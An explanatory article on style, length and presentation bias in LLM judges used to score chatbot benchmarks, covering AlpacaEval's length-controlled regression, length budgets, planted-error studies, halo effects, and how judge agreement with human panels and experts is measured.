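# Style and presentation bias in LLM-judged benchmarks after length control, and checking with judge panels and human ratings

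## How LLM judges work and what length control removes

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that developers prompt to assess the answers of other language models. Developers use LLM judges when there is no answer key. A script can grade a multiple-choice answer, but a request for a travel blog post has many good answers, and human raters are slow and expensive. A judge can compare thousands of answers at modest cost, so many benchmarks rank chatbots by a judge's verdicts.

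The ranking then depends on what the judge favours. This includes substance, meaning whether an answer is correct and covers what the user asked for, and style, meaning its formatting, tone and choice of words. A judge may also favour an answer simply because it is long. Researchers noticed this effect early and developed length control, in which they estimate or enforce the verdicts the judge would give if both answers were equally long. The correction works to a useful degree, but it leaves most of the judge's style preferences in place.

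### From verdicts to scores

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the method and compared its verdicts with people's. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A judge can also score a single answer out of ten, which takes fewer judgments when there are many models but may miss small differences. The study compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, on 80 two-turn questions. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties counted, both figures fell to about two thirds.

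These numbers helped justify the use of LLM judges, but Zheng and colleagues also reported faults. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. To address this, they asked the judge twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. To test whether judges favor longer answers, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase the list and insert the copy above the original, which made each answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

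Benchmarks add verdicts up into a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against one fixed baseline or against a set of other models. The Bradley–Terry model goes a step further and turns wins and losses into one strength score per model. It gives each model i a number θ(i) and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(i) − θ(j)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, and finding the scores that best fit a record of verdicts is a logistic regression. Only the difference between two scores matters, and it is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A difference of 0 means a win rate of 50%, a difference of 0.4 means 60%, and a difference of 1 means 73%. If one model scores 1.0 above the baseline and another scores 0.4 above it, the first model's predicted win rate against the second is 65%, even if no judge compared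 the two.

On this scale, separate influences on a verdict add up. A better answer might contribute 0.5 and extra length another 0.3, and the sum goes into the logistic function. Length control by regression depends on this additivity, because if length has its own term in the sum, the analyst can delete that term.

### AlpacaEval

The best-known case of length control comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Stanford researchers built to track the development of their chatbot, Alpaca. The benchmark is now dated, but its design is simple and its results are public. It has 805 instructions similar to those users typed into Alpaca's web demo. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline model each answer every instruction. A judge sees the two answers in random order and returns the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, times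 100. A model as good as the baseline scores 50, and the baseline scores exactly 50 against itself.

tatsu-lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* initially used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, as its baseline, and already included a warning that the judges may favour longer outputs. Later, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo was both baseline and judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for that model, so any model added to the leaderboard after that date would need a different judge from the one that scored all the others.

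AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first because human raters in their data also favoured longer answers. Then developers began to compete on the leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding one line to the baseline model's prompt could change its score substantially. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when asked to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

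### The regression, term by term

Dubois and colleagues framed their correction as a question about a world that does not exist: what would the win rate be if the evaluated model's answers had the same length as the baseline's? To estimate it, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For an evaluated model m, the baseline b and an instruction x,

P(m wins) = logistic[ θ(m) − θ(b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x) ].

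The model term, θ(m) − θ(b), is a difference between two strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. It is the same for all 805 instructions and is meant to measure how good the model's answers are in general.

In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences, so d / s is the gap in standard deviations. The function tanh limits the result to between −1 and 1. A gap of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and a gap of two becomes 0.96, so the second standard deviation of extra length adds much less than the first. The coefficient φ, which the regression estimates separately for each model, measures how strongly length is linked to the judge's verdicts.

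The instruction term accounts for some tasks suiting the baseline better than others. The number γ(x) is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ(m) − ψ(b) measures how closely the evaluated model's results follow that difficulty. The term absorbs variation that would otherwise make the estimates of the model and length terms less precise, but it does not correct any bias.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties γ(x) with a joint regression over all models on the leaderboard. They then hold γ(x) fixed and fit the remaining coefficients for one model at a time, so adding a new model does not change the other models' scores.

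Then comes the step that gives the method its name. Equal lengths mean d = 0, and tanh(0) = 0, so the length term vanishes. The length-controlled win rate is 100 times the average, over all instructions, of

logistic[ θ(m) − θ(b) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x) ].

The length-controlled result is a prediction about answers the model did not write, made without shortening any answers or collecting new verdicts from the judge. Like any prediction outside the data, it can be unreliable. If a model's answers are nearly always much shorter than the baseline's, few comparisons lie near d = 0, and the estimate there depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

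Someone can exploit this by truncating a model's weaker answers. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a plain version of the regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted 25.9% at equal length. To counter this, they added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. The penalty lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate, and hardly changed ordinary models' scores.

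### What the correction achieved

Under length control the baseline model's range across the concise and verbose prompts narrowed from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Results for weaker models were more mixed:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose prompt | Length-controlled win rate, concise to verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
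| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

After length control, the prompt no longer affects Mixtral's score. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between the concise and verbose prompts shrinks only from 14 points to 12, although it also becomes smaller relative to the scores, which are higher after the correction. Dubois and colleagues report that the relative spread, averaged over the models they tested, fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining spread may not be bias, because a model that tries to give more detail may write a better answer, and length control should preserve that improvement.

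Length control also changed the order of the leaderboard. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were slightly more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. Several open models that wrote longer answers than the baseline fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues thought this fitted the suspicion that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranking with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. Across the 38 models in both rankings, length control raised the rank correlation (1 means an identical order) from 0.94 to 0.98. That gain is notable because 0.94 leaves little room for improvement, but with so few models it could be due to chance (p = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Arena voters also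 respond to presentation, which is why Dubois and colleagues call their votes a silver standard. A high correlation with the Arena therefore cannot rule out a style bias that the benchmark's judge shares with the voters.

They also tried two simpler corrections. The first averages the model's win rate when its answer is longer with its win rate when its answer is shorter. This reached a correlation of 0.95, but gaming it with the truncation trick raised a model's score by 41 points. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Its correlation was 0.96, nearly as high as the regression's, and it resisted truncation better, but the result can no longer be interpreted as a win rate.

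### What stays in the model term

This invented example shows what the regression cannot remove. Suppose a model's answers match the baseline's in content on every instruction, so an unbiased judge would give the model a 50% win rate. The model uses more headings and bullet points, and the judge's preference for these adds 0.4 log-odds. On a typical instruction, its answer is also one standard deviation longer, and the length coefficient is 0.8, so length adds 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61 log-odds.

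| Verdict | Log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.40 + 0.61 = 1.01 | 73% |
| Length-controlled | 0.40 | 60% |
| Unbiased | 0 | 50% |

Length control removes 13 of the 23 undeserved points. The other ten would look the same on the leaderboard as points earned by quality. They come from residual style bias, a preference for style that remains after length control and departs from the standard the benchmark's owner chose for the judge.

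Style biases other than length survive length control because the regression has no terms for them. If a model formats all its answers in much the same way, the judge's reward for formatting adds a constant to every comparison. That constant ends up in the model term, the only constant the regression can adjust. If the reward is 0.4 and the difference in content is zero, the estimate of θ(m) − θ(b) is still 0.4. A cheerful tone, familiar wording or a resemblance to the judge's own model family (models from one developer and line) has the same effect if the judge favors it.

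An exception arises because long answers tend to contain more bullet points than short ones. To the extent that formatting and length rise and fall together from one instruction to the next, the regression cannot separate their effects and includes both in φ. If this applies to 0.1 of the 0.4, the length coefficient is about 0.93 instead of 0.8, and zeroing the length term removes that 0.1 too. The length-controlled win rate then falls to 57%, which is closer to the truth only because formatting happens to vary with length.

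The same mechanism can remove credit that a model deserves. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more of what the user asked, φ absorbs part of that merit and the correction removes it. Length control thus removes effects that vary with length, whether they reflect bias or quality, and leaves other effects in place. The documentation of tatsu-lab's *AlpacaEval* still warns that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include further terms for other biases, and later work did this for formatting and tone.

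### Making the answers equally long

A benchmark owner can avoid the prediction by comparing answers that are actually similar in length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) did this for AlpacaEval by varying the length of the baseline answers. They had GPT-4 answer all 805 instructions five times, once in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words, and compared each model's answer with the GPT-4 answer from the same band.

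They started from the idea that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. In their tests, answers padded by repeating the same text three times lost to the originals. They also used length-matching to measure how much of a known improvement came from length alone. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had lengthened a 70-billion-parameter model's answers from an average of 184 words to 267. The training raised the model's win rate by 8.3 points against the fixed baseline and by 7.0 points against length-matched references, so most of the gain remained after length-matching.

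Hu and colleagues then asked 25 people who work with language models to vote on the same pairs as the judge. For three styles of GPT-4 answer, the judge's length-matched win rates came within about one point of the human rates, while the regression's differed from the human rates by 7 to 24 points. The gap was largest for concise answers, which had a win rate of 10.8% with humans, 16.0% with the raw judge and 35.2% in the length-controlled estimate. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But the comparison is uneven, because the human voters saw short answers next to long ones, whereas the regression estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal. If people also prefer fuller answers, the two numbers should differ. A fair test would need human votes on concise answers lengthened to match the answers they were compared with.

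The other option is to control the length of the evaluated answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) did this with summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four open-weight language models wrote the summaries, and four LLM judges compared them in pairs. Each summary had to be a tenth as long as its article, give or take 10%. The models were asked for a word count, but only 7% to 60% of their first drafts fell within this range, depending on the model. A program therefore counted the words and sent back any draft outside the range with the count and the target, repeating this as needed. All but 4 of the 800 summaries eventually met the requirement.

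When the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer summary 74% of the time with the first drafts and 57% of the time with the length budget. The average difference in length between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the correlation between length and verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16.

It is hard to say how much of the 74% was bias. One of the four models typically wrote first drafts less than a quarter as long as the target. Summaries that short must leave out facts, so a judge that prefers the longer rival may well be right. Zarei and colleagues say that one can attribute the preferences that remain under the budget "more confidently" to content than to verbosity. That is reasonable for verbosity, but the budget equalises only the word count, and a judge could still be choosing by tone, phrasing or sentence rhythm. The study used no human ratings, as its authors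 state, so it cannot separate a sound preference for content from a remaining preference for style. The word counter also does not check whether repeated rewriting has damaged a summary.

With length controlled, the order of the summaries strongly affected the judges' choices. Zarei and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and a judge that changes its choice when the order changes must be wrong at least once. When the judges had to pick a winner, the most consistent judge changed its choice in 24% of pairs and the least consistent in up to 53%. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could shift their preference from the first summary to the second.

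Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65% when the judge was allowed to call the summaries equal and wrote an assessment of each one, criterion by criterion, before comparing them. But much of the new consistency came from ties. The judge called the summaries equal in both orders in half to two thirds of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both in only 9 to 29%.

### Judges that dislike padding

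The reasoning behind both the regression and the length budget comes from earlier judges, which rewarded length. Some current judges penalize it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave seven LLM judges pairs of answers to questions in mathematics and science. Both answers reached the correct result, but one was clearer. GPT-4 Turbo had padded one of the two with redundant phrases. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a judge from the earlier generation, padding the less clear answer raised support for it by 13 percentage points.

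Padding the better answer made five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, more likely to reject it. It changed 10 to 19 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. Padding the weaker answer made almost no difference, probably because these judges already rejected that answer more than 90% of the time. The prompt had told all of them to ignore length. The order of the answers had a large effect in the summary study but a small one on the 2026 judges here, changing at most 6 verdicts per 100, compared with 21 and 37 for the two older judges. These results need not conflict, because the summaries were close in quality and the answers here often were not.

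Marking down padding is not necessarily a fault, since redundant phrases make an answer less clear and the better answer stood out for its clarity. But it does mean that we can't assume which way a judge leans on length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length preference close to zero for all 21 judges it tested, but warns against generalising beyond one prompt and one way of measuring. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some judges clearly preferred longer answers and another slightly preferred shorter ones.

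A length budget works whether the judge favors longer or shorter answers, because it removes the difference in length itself. The regression can also correct for either preference, because φ can be positive or negative. If the judge favors shorter answers, φ is negative, and setting the length term to zero raises a long-winded model's score instead of lowering it. But the coefficients have to be fitted to verdicts from the judge now in use. A correction fitted to GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 could push a 2026 ranking in the wrong direction.

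## Choosing the standard a judge should meet

Before anyone can measure style bias, the benchmark's owner has to define a correct verdict. A judge's preference for answers with headings is appropriate if the benchmark aims to predict which answers users will choose and users share that preference, but it distorts the result if the benchmark aims to rank models by the accuracy of their medical advice.

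In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this standard in terms of how a verdict should respond to edits. Rewriting a chatty answer in formal language should change a verdict on its tone, but not a verdict on whether its claims go further than the evidence. The size of the edit doesn't matter, because changing two words can reverse the correct verdict and rewriting a paragraph can leave it the same.

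The standard also separates two faults that need different remedies. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses "bias" only for verdicts that shift with features irrelevant to the task, such as tone or formatting. Missing a false statement, such as a wrong date, is an error of judgment rather than a preference, and correcting for style will not help a judge find such mistakes.

### Users, experts and answer keys

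One possible standard is what ordinary users prefer. Most chatbots serve the public, and users know best whether an answer met their need. This standard also treats clear presentation as part of quality, so a judge that ignored it would be worse. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, give the example of a detailed, accurate but complicated explanation of black holes, which is of little use to an eight-year-old. Headings can help a reader find the step they need, and a polite tone can make advice easier to accept.

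User votes are an imperfect standard because visitors to Chatbot Arena vote partly for formatting, and few people check facts before voting. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only the surface form of two answers. The predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the 80-question set that Zheng and colleagues had used to compare GPT-4 with people. A judge could therefore agree with the voters fairly often without understanding either answer. The voters may still have paid attention to content, since better answers are often better laid out.

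A second option is to ask experts, because in specialised fields fluent writing can hide faults that a layperson can't see. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes language models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee praised their style and language, but no model produced a legal judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. Experts are expensive, though, and they often disagree. Presentation also influences them, though they may prefer different qualities from laypeople, such as brevity.

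The third is to count only what someone can check, such as whether a maths answer is right, code runs, or a model refuses a dangerous request. This leaves little room for taste and gives the same result each time. But it leaves out much of what people ask chatbots for and gives no credit for a clear explanation.

An answer key also doesn't guarantee that a test of judges is free of surface cues. RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, includes a length control that keeps the better answer no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that this control reversed the length cue, so that always picking the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of pairs.

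An owner who treats clarity as part of quality still has to decide how much it should count. They might give a clear layout some credit but want a wrong dose of medicine to outweigh it. The studies below test whether judges weigh clarity against errors in a similar way.

### Planted errors

Wu and Aji compared several of these standards on the same answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the answers by hand where needed. Some answers had planted factual errors, some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner, and some were half the length. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1, and they compared the answers in pairs.

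The results are Elo ratings, which are similar to Bradley–Terry scores but use the scale used in chess. A lead of 110 points means an expected win rate of about 65%.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
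| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Poor grammar but correct facts, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Both LLM judges ranked answers with major factual errors above answers with poor grammar, and the experts did the opposite. GPT-4 also preferred a long answer with three minor errors to a short correct one, while the experts rated the two about equally. The crowdworkers barely distinguished between the answers.

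By the experts' standard, then, GPT-4 gave too much weight to language and length. The evidence is thin, though. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, and they counted as experts because they had a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not because they knew the topics. The prompt also asked the LLM judges to consider the level of detail, so some of their preference for longer answers came from the instructions.

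Wu and Aji then asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language, which improved GPT-4's judgments considerably. On accuracy, it now rated the short correct answer at 1158, and answers with poor grammar at 1018, minor factual errors at 993 and major factual errors at 794. It appropriately penalized the grammar mistakes under language, with a rating of 560.

Separate questions did not help the crowdworkers. They gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with major errors a rating of 955. Asking about accuracy only works if the rater can find the errors and checks for them.

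### The 2024 case against LLM judges

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that judges put style first. It studies Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users that, like AlpacaEval, compares each model with a fixed baseline. The judges and most of the models it used are now old, but the argument still shapes how people read such benchmarks.

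They began by comparing the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes. It correlated much less with LiveBench (0.51) and HELM (0.40), which are collections of questions with known answers. Those two correlated with each other at 0.94.

Whether that is a failure depends on the standard. The 0.81 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to predict users' votes, and the 0.40 for someone who wants correct answers. With only eight models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 would run from about −0.4 to nearly 0.9, so the gap between the two figures could be largely chance.

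Next, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that the judge compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across models, and averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges reweight the criteria they are given, with style and completeness getting the most weight.

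In another experiment, the researchers altered the answers of the top-scoring model, a small Llama model that had beaten GPT-4 on the benchmark. GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers in a new style, with instructions to keep every factual claim. For the factual edit, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand. GPT-4o mini then judged the results.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
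|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) to measure what the judges seemed to miss. It combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which together have 152,380 questions, each with a known answer.

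They used it to follow three models through direct preference optimisation. The model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Its world-knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, while its instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points and its safety score by 5.0. The other two models also improved on Arena-Hard and scored lower on world knowledge.

These results are the most persuasive part of the study because they don't rely on one judge to score both style and overall quality. They show that a judge's score can more than double while a model's knowledge slips, but not that style produced the gain. SOS-Bench doesn't measure how well a model explains things to a user, and the Arena-Hard scores weren't corrected for length.

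### Does style really outweigh substance?

The correlation of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks because the same judge gave the style score and the overall verdict in one reply, so a single impression of each answer may have driven both. Psychologists call this the halo effect, where a rater who likes something overall tends to rate its separate qualities highly too.

The judge's instructions defined good style as varied and creative, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. Yet Feuer and colleagues describe the winning model's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite". One sample opens by calling the user's question a fantastic idea, continues with a series of headed lists and closes by wishing the user luck. A judge that applied the definition should have marked this down. The high style scores make more sense if they reflected the judge's general opinion of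 the answers rather than their style.

A follow-up on the same benchmark supports this reading. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested four judges, including two open-weight reasoning models, and found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If scores for style, correctness and completeness rise and fall together, a high correlation between style and the verdict can't show that style determines the verdict.

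Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores a lot but not the order of the models, so the overlap did not come only from putting all the scores in one reply. The judge may form the same impression each time, or the better models may be better at most things. As a precaution, some newer evaluations, including *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), have the judge score one criterion at a time.

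In the follow-up, the five criteria together left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's individual verdicts unexplained, and as much as 90% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning turned off. But they explained almost all of the variation once a Bradley–Terry model had combined the verdicts. The 0.999 correlation from 2024 was also between models' total scores. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of the noise and can make a judge look far more systematic than its individual verdicts are.

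People also show halo effects, so overlap between criteria is not unique to LLM judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared LLM judges with trained human essay markers and found no credible evidence that the halo was stronger in the LLM judges. The result was sensitive to how the scores were calibrated, and the study does not settle whether the two groups differ in this respect.

The edited answers are also hard to compare with one another because the edits differ in size. Sarcasm alters every sentence, while the factual edit altered one claim in a long answer. In the published example, the edit changed one bullet point among more than a dozen, from advising the user to normalise some data to advising against it. The judge's prompt also asked for a "conversational and friendly" tone, so the judge was partly following its instructions when it penalised sarcasm. Compressing an answer as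 far as possible may remove explanations that the completeness criterion required.

Judges also sometimes miss wrong facts, or notice them but give them little weight. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes preferred an answer with major errors to a short correct one even after it had spotted the errors. Chen and colleagues provide evidence that newer judges miss errors. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and then made small edits. Some edits changed only the wording, and others changed the meaning, for example by turning a result about one river basin into a result about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

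Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose the cut-off between the two verdicts. At cut-offs where at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same when only the wording changed, the judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts on average after such changes. They changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. They were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than when it had become more certain.

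The 94.5% does not prove that current judges are indifferent to style, because the researchers picked cut-offs that made the verdicts stable. The 31.9% suggests that judges often miss small changes of substance, at least for this kind of claim. That would explain why judges in 2024 penalized one wrong fact only mildly, even if they did not prefer style over truth.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that interrupting an answer's reasoning with unrelated true statements made nearly all the judges less likely to accept the answer, apparently because its fluency had been helping it pass.

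*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that style explained very little of a judge's large scoring errors. The study took 72 student solutions on which the judge had made such errors and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the logic. The judge still made large errors on 88.9% of them. It had trouble following the students' reasoning, and correcting for formatting or tone would not fix that.

The later results support a narrower claim than the one in the 2024 paper's title. Presentation can sway judges, and they can miss errors of substance, but we cannot tell from the near-perfect correlation how they weigh presentation against substance.

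### Consistent ratings of different things

The choice of standard should depend on validity as well as on how closely raters agree. Validity is whether the scores measure what the benchmark's owner wants to know. Agreement among raters, or between one rater's repeated scores, is called reliability. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that people have adopted LLM judges faster than they have studied either property.

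LLM judges tend to do well on reliability. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found them more self-consistent than human experts and far more so than crowdworkers. But a judge that always gave the same score would be perfectly consistent and useless. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, a reliability figure also depends on which answers the judge scored, and finding where a judge errs requires trusted labels.

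A short study of human raters showed how much reliability and validity can differ. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. SummEval kept the two panels' ratings separate, which few such datasets do.

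The judge was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' averages. A developer would have called the judge fairly good if they had only the expert ratings, but worthless if they had only the crowd ratings.

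A better judge would not have agreed more closely with the crowd. As Narayanan moved from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times as large, the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd stayed near zero. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

The crowdworkers were not answering at random either, since one crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Narayanan puts the reliability of the averaged ratings at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 means perfectly repeatable.

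Both panels can be reliable and still have almost nothing in common, as an invented example shows. Suppose every crowdworker gives a 5 to all summaries of one article and a 3 to all summaries of another. The crowdworkers agree perfectly, but each of the 16 systems summarised both articles, so every system averages 4 and the ratings can't be used to tell which is better. Now suppose the experts give the same score to all summaries from one system, whatever the article. They also agree perfectly, and their ratings rank the systems.

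The real ratings showed a weaker form of this pattern. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but about 1% in the crowd's, which is what one would expect by chance. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowd's ratings were therefore almost useless for a benchmark that ranks systems, even though they were reliable.

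This doesn't make the experts right. Some of the gap may come from procedure, since the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Narayanan does not identify the cause. The crowd's scores also don't represent what users prefer, because the crowdworkers had the same instructions as the experts and scored the same four qualities. Anyone reporting a judge's agreement with humans should name the panel and check that its ratings distinguish the systems at all.

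### An AI judge beside human experts

Experts on a panel also disagree with each other, and a recent benchmark shows how much they can disagree. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 tasks based on business decisions from their own work. Two experts then scored each answer from six leading AI models on five attributes, compared it with a checklist for that task, and ranked the answers by preference. The work took more than 4,000 hours.

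One of the five attributes, communication, covered whether the answer led to a recommendation and was clearly structured and concise enough for an executive. Presentation was therefore part of the standard, but the experts did not simply reward more of it. GPT-5.5 scored relatively poorly on communication, which Arnal and colleagues attribute to the extreme length of its answers.

Pairs of experts agreed only modestly when ranking the same answers. Their preference rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.34, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Rankings from their checklists agreed more, at 0.43, because specific requirements left less room for personal taste.

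DeepSeek V4-Pro, the only LLM judge in the study, completed the same assessments. Its agreement with an individual expert was 0.47 for preference rankings and 0.51 for checklist rankings, higher than the experts' agreement with one another. Arnal and colleagues warn against concluding that it represents expert opinion better than a single expert does, because they regard its higher agreement as an artefact of scores that are too spread out.

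| Model | Experts' mean score (1–5) | Judge's mean score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |

The wide spread is real, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the answers, so stretching the scores would not by itself raise it, but scoring more consistently would. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.29, as they did here on the five attributes, and the rest is independent noise, a rater who captured what they share without any noise would correlate at about 0.54 with each of them. A judge can therefore agree with experts more than they agree with each other just by being more consistent, without understanding the tasks any better.

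In EuroExec, the judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, which is enough for a leaderboard but not for deciding whether a model meets a professional standard. EuroExec counts a task as solved only if the answer averages at least 3.0 on the five attributes and fulfils at least 60% of the checklist. The experts gave Mistral Large an overall average of 3.04 and the judge gave it 2.72, which are on opposite sides of the 3.0 threshold.

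## Testing a judge with answers that differ only in presentation

Once a benchmark's owner has decided how much presentation should count, they can check whether a judge gives it that much weight. The judge's past verdicts are poor evidence of this. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that 43% of the answers GPT-4 preferred in AlpacaEval's records contained bold text, compared with 17% of those it rejected. For human votes in Chatbot Arena, the figures were 8% and 5%. GPT-4 may well like bold text more than people do, but the two sets of answers came from different prompts and models, and if the better models also used more bold text, their answers may have won on content.

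A tester can avoid this problem by showing the judge two versions of the same answer.

### Calculating a bias score

The tester takes an answer and changes one feature, for example by removing the bold text, while leaving the words alone. The judge compares the two versions twice, in opposite orders, and may declare a tie. After repeating this with many answers, the tester calculates

bias score = P(prefers target) − P(prefers other).

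The target is the version with the feature, and each P is a share of all verdicts, including ties. A judge that always prefers the target scores +1, and one that always prefers the other version scores −1. If the feature should carry no weight, the judge should always declare a tie and score 0. If the judge is meant to predict users' choices, its score should match the score calculated from users' choices on the same pairs. A judge that picks at random also scores 0, so the tester should report the share of ties as well.

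Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo this way. They collected 200 answers that contained bold text, removed the bolding, and had the judge compare the two versions of each. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 160 pairs and the plain version in 2, and called 38 pairs equal. Its bias score is (160 − 2) / 200 = +0.79, with a margin of error of about ±0.06. Counting each tie as half a win gives the bold version a win rate of 89.5%.

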